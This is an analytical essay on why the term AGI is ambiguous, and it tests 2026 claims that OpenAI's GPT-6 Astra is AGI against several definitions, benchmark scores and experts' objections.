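In *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, compares AGI to a cloud to explain why the term has become less useful. From a distance, people can point to a cloud without knowing where its edges are. Toner argues that today's systems are inside the cloud, because their uneven abilities satisfy some definitions long before others. She would instead name a specific milestone, such as fully automated AI research or AI that no longer needs people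 to supply its energy and chips.

Defenders of the term can answer that writers can define a vague word more precisely for their own use. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Morris defends the levels of AGI as a "very practical, empirical definition". Aguilera Briones cites the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's method of replacing an everyday concept with a more precise one for a particular purpose, as physicists did when they replaced "warm" with temperature. A more precise meaning helps only if readers know which meaning the writer has chosen, so a writer who uses "AGI" for Competent AGI should say so.

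Replacement terms need thresholds too. Toner recommends "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's, because everything the word might mean is still far off. A reply on LessWrong, *The term AGI is almost useless at this point (linkpost)*, disagrees, arguing that superintelligence may be close in fields where a computer can check the answers. Google DeepMind's papers already set two different standards for "superintelligence".

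"Transformative AI" can be defined more precisely. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a test from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI passes the test for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI, and transformative AI arrives when AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. This sets a numerical threshold, but a tester must still choose which year's wages to use, as with OpenAI's definition. The test could also miss a system that transforms the economy without being hired for a job, for example by inventing a cheap source of energy.

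Even a named capability can be ambiguous. A commenter on the LessWrong post asks when humans became able to design a rocket to the Moon. The usual answer is the 1960s. But one could also say the Stone Age, because people already had the brains and lacked only the right surroundings, or never, because no one person can do it alone with a notepad. A milestone for AI therefore has to specify the tools, help and time allowed. The post's author points out that specific milestones have the advantage of making forecasts easier to prove wrong.

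### When a decision needs the label

A decision needs the term "AGI" if it depends on a promise, contract or law that already uses it. For example, OpenAI promises in its Charter to help a rival that comes close to building AGI. To keep that promise, OpenAI has to decide what AGI means and how to judge whether a rival is close. It can't substitute a coding test, because a rival could excel at coding and still be far from AGI as the Charter defines it.

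In other cases, it is better to name the capability that would change the decision. Aguilera Briones notes that research on how AI systems behave and what risks they pose can proceed without the label. Sarma and colleagues list the automation of scientific research as a separate target, meaning AI that can do original research, from hypothesis to experiment, at or above expert level. A government worried that AI could speed up AI development should measure how much of that research AI systems can complete without human help, and decide in advance what result would trigger stricter security. A system might reach that point but fail Legg's definition because it forgets every conversation. In that case, a government that waited for AGI in Legg's sense would tighten security too late.

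## Judging one claim by every definition: GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, senior figures at OpenAI and Nvidia claimed that AGI had arrived, or nearly arrived, with OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. Whether the claim holds depends on which of the five definitions is used, and for most of them the test that would decide it is missing.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

At the press briefing for Astra's launch on September 3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made three claims. He thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also predicted that people would later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes his own opinion: "For me personally, I do think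 we're there."

He had been less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He already spoke of an AGI era, but he thought Astra, the model before it or the model after it might be the one to cross most people's threshold.

OpenAI didn't formally claim in its launch materials that Astra was AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. On the launch page, it called Astra its most intelligent and aligned model, as Goldstuck points out in *AI is now superior to humans*. Because Brockman is OpenAI's president and spoke at its briefing, people may take his opinion for the company's. But he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), told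 reporters he would leave it "up to the reader" to decide whether Astra qualified.

Jensen Huang was less cautious. On September 6, he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). According to Fortune, he had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, but he was then using a test suggested by the podcaster Lex Fridman, which was whether AI could build a billion-dollar business. If AGI had been achieved by March, it can't also have arrived in September unless Huang had changed his definition. TechSpot (2026) thought he sounded both times as if he were trying to sell more chips.

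Neither man named a test that Astra had passed to qualify as AGI. Brockman celebrated its ARC-AGI-3 result and emphasised its ability to operate a computer, but he didn't say what score on either would be enough.

### The AGI Society's comparison

On September 10, the AGI Society, which is associated with the field's annual conference, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. Some of the older ones are close to one of the five definitions, while others test something different:

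| Test | What the machine must do | Closest definition |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation Game | Pass for a person in conversation | None of the five |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't explain from its design | None of the five |
| Coffee Test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen | None of the five |
| Robot Student Test | Take university courses and earn a degree | Shanahan |
| Employment Test | Do the jobs that people do for pay | OpenAI |
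| Anytime Universal Intelligence Test | Adapt to a series of computer-generated environments | Legg and Hutter's formula |

The Society also included newer benchmarks, Google DeepMind's levels, and research on robots and self-driving cars. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the Society sorted the evidence into direct results for Astra, results from earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable test. It had direct results for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, but relied on earlier GPT models for the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test. It concluded that the published evidence didn't yet justify calling Astra AGI.

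Results from earlier models are weaker evidence about Astra than they may seem, because a new model can be worse than its predecessor at some tasks. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on independent tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents. A missing result doesn't count against Astra, because it may be able to do something that nobody has tested.

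The list also includes a test by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. They chose ten tasks for a bet about what AI could do by the end of 2027, and agreed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Many people can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning the basics of a new video game, but three require books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

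A system that completes every task except these three scores seven out of ten and fails, so passing requires at least one achievement that very few people ever manage. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. Since a few people win these prizes, the test is perhaps closer to Legg's full AGI, but it is certainly much harder than his minimal AGI.

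Astra has done things that resemble two of the ten tasks. It learned the games in ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI used it to turn a mathematical proof into a form that software can check. But the bet requires a system to learn almost any new video game and to convert arbitrary proofs, so one set of grid games and one proof aren't enough.

### The other scores

OpenAI also published many results of its own. The table gives the ones most often cited in the debate, apart from those of ARC-AGI-3.

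| Test | What it measures | Astra's score | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Expert-level mathematics | 97.6% | Everything except mathematics |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% | Work away from a screen |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks in real software | 59.3% | Physical work and long working relationships |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Software engineering and system administration | 57.9% | Work outside computing |
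| ExploitBench | Building attacks on software | 100% | Almost everything an ordinary person does |

Astra's improvement over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was moderate on some benchmarks. Sol scored 53.6% on Agents' Last Exam and 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra improved much more in speed than in accuracy, cutting the time per task from about 75 minutes to about 40.

OpenAI ran its tests in a research environment or through its programming interface, and it warns that Astra may behave differently in ChatGPT. Live Science cites a *Fortune* report that a draft of the announcement gave an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6%, whereas the final version gave 99.9%. ARC Prize lists both scores, 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the better setting. The change matters little here, but two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike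 Hardy, suspect a wider practice of rerunning tests with slightly different prompts, software or computing power to get the best possible score.

Independent results were mixed. Goldstuck reports that Astra and Sol both scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66. Astra's score is compatible with OpenAI's claims, because a model can improve at using computers while its average over a different set of tests stays the same. Live Science, however, treats the score as contradicting those claims.

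### Legg and Shanahan

Minimal AGI is the most suitable version of Legg's definition here. Astra's mathematics results are almost irrelevant to it because most people can't solve any problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier. OSWorld is more relevant because it tests tasks that many people do every day, such as filling in forms and moving files. Astra failed about 27% of OSWorld's tasks, but we would need ordinary computer users' scores under the same conditions to know whether it is worse than they are.

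Most people can also admit when they don't know something. In OpenAI's tests, Astra made things up 4.2% of the time, down from 12.2% for Sol. In Artificial Analysis's tests, the rate was 51%, down from 92%. The two sets of tests evidently differ greatly, so neither figure shows how often Astra makes things up in general. Still, the tests with the higher rate are a good place to start looking for a weakness.

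The verdict is undetermined. Legg's procedure includes a months-long search for failures, and Huang posted his claim three days after the launch. Astra would qualify if search teams found no common task that it can't do, but a reliable failure at even one, such as keeping track of who is related to whom in a family story, would be enough to reject the claim.

Shanahan's definition, as read here, requires learning that lasts but allows Astra to keep what it learns in files. Astra's near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score with OpenAI's own memory features is strong evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games quickly, but such games are only a small part of the range of tasks a human can learn.

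Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system stores memories in its weights or in a "scratchpad" of written notes is a detail, and that notes had worked surprisingly well. This view is reasonable and consistent with Shanahan's wording. He also said that some instructions OpenAI had written for earlier models made Astra perform worse, because it could find better methods by itself. If so, Astra needs less teaching for familiar kinds of work, but the example doesn't show that it can learn an unfamiliar job over several weeks and still remember the lessons a month later.

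According to Diario TI, Forrester's analysts consider Astra a form of AGI but accept that the learning they observed was limited to a single session. So this verdict is also undetermined. A tester could look for evidence either way by training Astra like a new employee and retesting it a month later. One good result wouldn't show that Astra can learn the full range of skills, so the tester would have to repeat the experiment with very different ones, such as a new language and a new kind of design work.

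### OpenAI and Suleyman

To apply the definition in OpenAI's Charter, we chose to include physical work, measure work by wages, and compare Astra with ordinary workers in each job, which is an easier standard to meet than comparison with the best workers.

Astra can't do physical work such as laying bricks, cooking or changing a dressing, so to outperform people at more than half of all paid work, it would have to outperform them at nearly all other work. OpenAI's results don't come close to showing that. Astra completed 59.3% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% of those in AutomationBench. These percentages aren't shares of the economy, and people would fail some of the tasks too. But Astra wasn't consistently better than OpenAI's previous model, Sol, which ranked above it on Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval.

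By this reading, Astra doesn't meet the definition. If the Charter covers only desk work, we can't tell whether Astra meets it, because an AI could fail many office tasks and still do better than the average employee. In either case, Astra would meet the definition if it did better than employees in clearly more than half of a random sample of jobs, weighted by pay.

Brockman could reply that Astra's skill with computers matters more than its current scores. Earlier AI agents often needed a programmer to connect them to each piece of software separately, whereas Astra can use the same screen, mouse and keyboard as a person. That gives it access to many more tasks, but doing an accountant's job takes more than access to an accounting program.

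Suleyman's concept is ACI, and whether Astra meets it is undetermined because none of the scores above comes from running a real business. The OSWorld tasks took Astra well under an hour on average, so they can't show whether it would still remember in the third month what it had promised a factory in the first. Five or more successes in 20 independent runs would be fairly good evidence that Astra is an ACI, while 20 failures would be good evidence that it isn't one yet.

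Astra almost certainly doesn't meet Suleyman's much stricter 2023 description of AGI. A system that outdid the smartest humans at every cognitive skill should rarely fail at ordinary computer tasks.

### Agüera y Arcas and Norvig

If generality alone is enough, Astra is AGI. A user can describe almost any task in words, and Astra will make a serious attempt at it, even if no one built it for that task. To overturn this verdict, someone would have to find a large class of tasks that people can describe but Astra can't attempt.

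Agüera y Arcas told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", which was years before Astra. Someone who relies on his definition can call Astra AGI but can't say that AGI arrived with its launch in September 2026.

It is undetermined whether Astra also meets the essay's stronger claim, about competence, because someone would first have to set a minimum score and test Astra on a representative sample of tasks.

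### Astra on DeepMind's scale

Astra belongs in the general column of the levels of AGI because it can handle a wide range of subjects and learn new tasks, at least within a session. It is at least Emerging AGI, the level where Morris and colleagues placed the much weaker chatbots of 2023.

To be Competent AGI, Astra has to reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. It very probably exceeds that in mathematics. On 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person who finished the level, but this doesn't show how far above the median it ranks. OpenAI's scores for computer use and office work are shares of tasks completed, and converting them into percentiles would require human results on the same tasks. The scale also requires metacognition, and Astra's remains uncertain because its results on the two tests of invented answers differed so much.

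Forrester calls Astra "barely competent" AGI, but this isn't evidence that Astra has reached DeepMind's Competent level. Forrester analysts Brian Hopkins and Mike Gualtieri base the label on learning, collaboration and building tools. They concede that Astra still collaborates unreliably, and their category allows for close supervision. An AI could meet their criteria without outperforming half of skilled adults at most tasks, which DeepMind's level requires.

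The verdicts are as follows:

| Standard | Reading | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Can do the cognitive tasks people typically do | Undetermined | A months-long search that finds no common failure, or one that does |
| Shanahan | Can learn as broad a range of cognitive tasks as a human, and retain the skills | Undetermined | Lessons in several unfamiliar jobs, with a test a month later |
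| OpenAI | Outperforms ordinary workers at most paid work by wages, including physical work | Not met | Better results than employees in clearly more than half of a random sample of jobs |
| Suleyman | Is an ACI, which can make $1 million from $100,000 | Undetermined | 20 independent runs with real money |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Can attempt almost any task a user describes | Met | A large class of such tasks that it can't attempt |
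| DeepMind's levels | General column, compared with skilled adults | At least Emerging; Competent undetermined | Percentiles for a broad set of tasks, including metacognitive ones |

### Credit for another model's proof

Within days of these claims, OpenAI claimed to have proved that a smooth flow can stop being smooth under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether this could happen, and the question is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

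According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced this proof. OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it, which means rewriting each step so that a computer can check it. This work is difficult and useful, but it is a different achievement from finding the proof.

A business columnist on Mondaq shows how easily the two can be confused. He discusses Astra, Huang's claim and the proof together, divides AGI into four thresholds, and considers the first, the ability to reason and combine knowledge, already met. He writes that the proof would be an example of this ability if it survives peer review. His verdict is about AI in general, so he can count results from several models. But a reader who repeats it as "Astra has reached the first threshold" has combined one system's proof with another's scores.

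The proof was also uncertain at the time. Within hours, according to Mondaq, two mathematicians with a new proof of a similar result raised doubts about how OpenAI had reached its own. OpenAI denied the allegation. Even if the proof is correct, it would strengthen the internal model's case more under Legg's definition of full AGI than under his minimal version, which doesn't require solving a famous problem.

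### Definitions that change halfway

Another common mistake is to use one definition to show that Astra is AGI and a different one to draw conclusions from this. For example:

1. Astra learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people, so it is AGI.
2. AGI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.
3. Therefore, Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

The first step uses a definition based on learning, and the second uses OpenAI's. Neither step provides evidence for the conclusion they lead to together, though each sounds reasonable alone. An investor who accepted that conclusion might expect Astra to replace most of a company's staff within a year, based on its results in grid games.

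The press made this mistake easier by giving different versions of OpenAI's definition. The Next Web used "generally smarter than humans", which comes from OpenAI's 2023 statement. Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI once defined AGI as a system that can do "all" economically valuable work as well as or better than humans. The Charter requires a system to outperform humans at "most" of that work, so Fortune's version is stricter about how much work the system must do and more lenient about how well it must do it. A reader of both articles could reach opposite verdicts on Astra and believe that both applied OpenAI's definition.

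Critics can switch definitions too. Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the debate to the ten tasks in his bet after helping to develop the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, which is based on a well-educated adult. Marcus and Brundage wrote the list of tasks long before Astra, so he didn't invent it to exclude the new model. But the bet sets a much higher standard, because a well-educated adult doesn't have to write a prize-winning book. If Astra met the definition but not the bet's standard, Marcus would need to say which he meant by AGI.

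### What the critics measured

Within hours, Marcus objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports him as saying that Astra falls short of conventional definitions because its progress in areas such as programming doesn't establish general ability. His standard combines the ten tasks with what Quattrociocchi and colleagues, including Marcus, had earlier called "real world flexibility". By that standard, the narrow range of the published tests is a good reason to doubt that Astra is AGI, though it doesn't prove that Astra would fail broader tests.

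His first reaction, quoted by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, was that Astra looked "pretty impressive" and that several reports suggested a genuine advance. He also felt vindicated, because he had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra appeared to create and use them.

Ben Goertzel, who has been using Astra, told Musser that it lacks a creative spark. He is judging it by creativity, a criterion in Shanahan's book, and perhaps by the highest human achievements, a criterion for Legg's full AGI. His experience is useful evidence because he chose the tasks himself, but it is one expert's impression. Many people who easily meet Legg's minimal standard also lack the originality Goertzel is looking for.

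Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched "all human cognitive capabilities". This standard doesn't quite match any of the five definitions. It is stricter than Legg's minimal AGI and closer to full AGI, since no single person has all human cognitive capabilities. Walsh also pointed out that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence, and doubted that a single test for AGI would ever exist.

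Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, also doesn't believe that Astra is AGI. Her reason is that no definition or measure is stable enough to judge it by. This supports leaving the question open more than it supports a "no", because the same lack would prevent anyone from showing that Astra isn't AGI.

Walsh's other remark is easier to test. He offered to eat his hat if people didn't find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". This test is similar to Legg's search for failures but uses a much younger reference group. Researchers could ask children to follow a story told in pictures, learn a playground game from a video or work out why a cartoon character is sulking, and then give Astra the same tasks. If nearly all the children succeeded at one of them and Astra repeatedly failed, Walsh would be right, and Astra would also fail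 Legg's definition.
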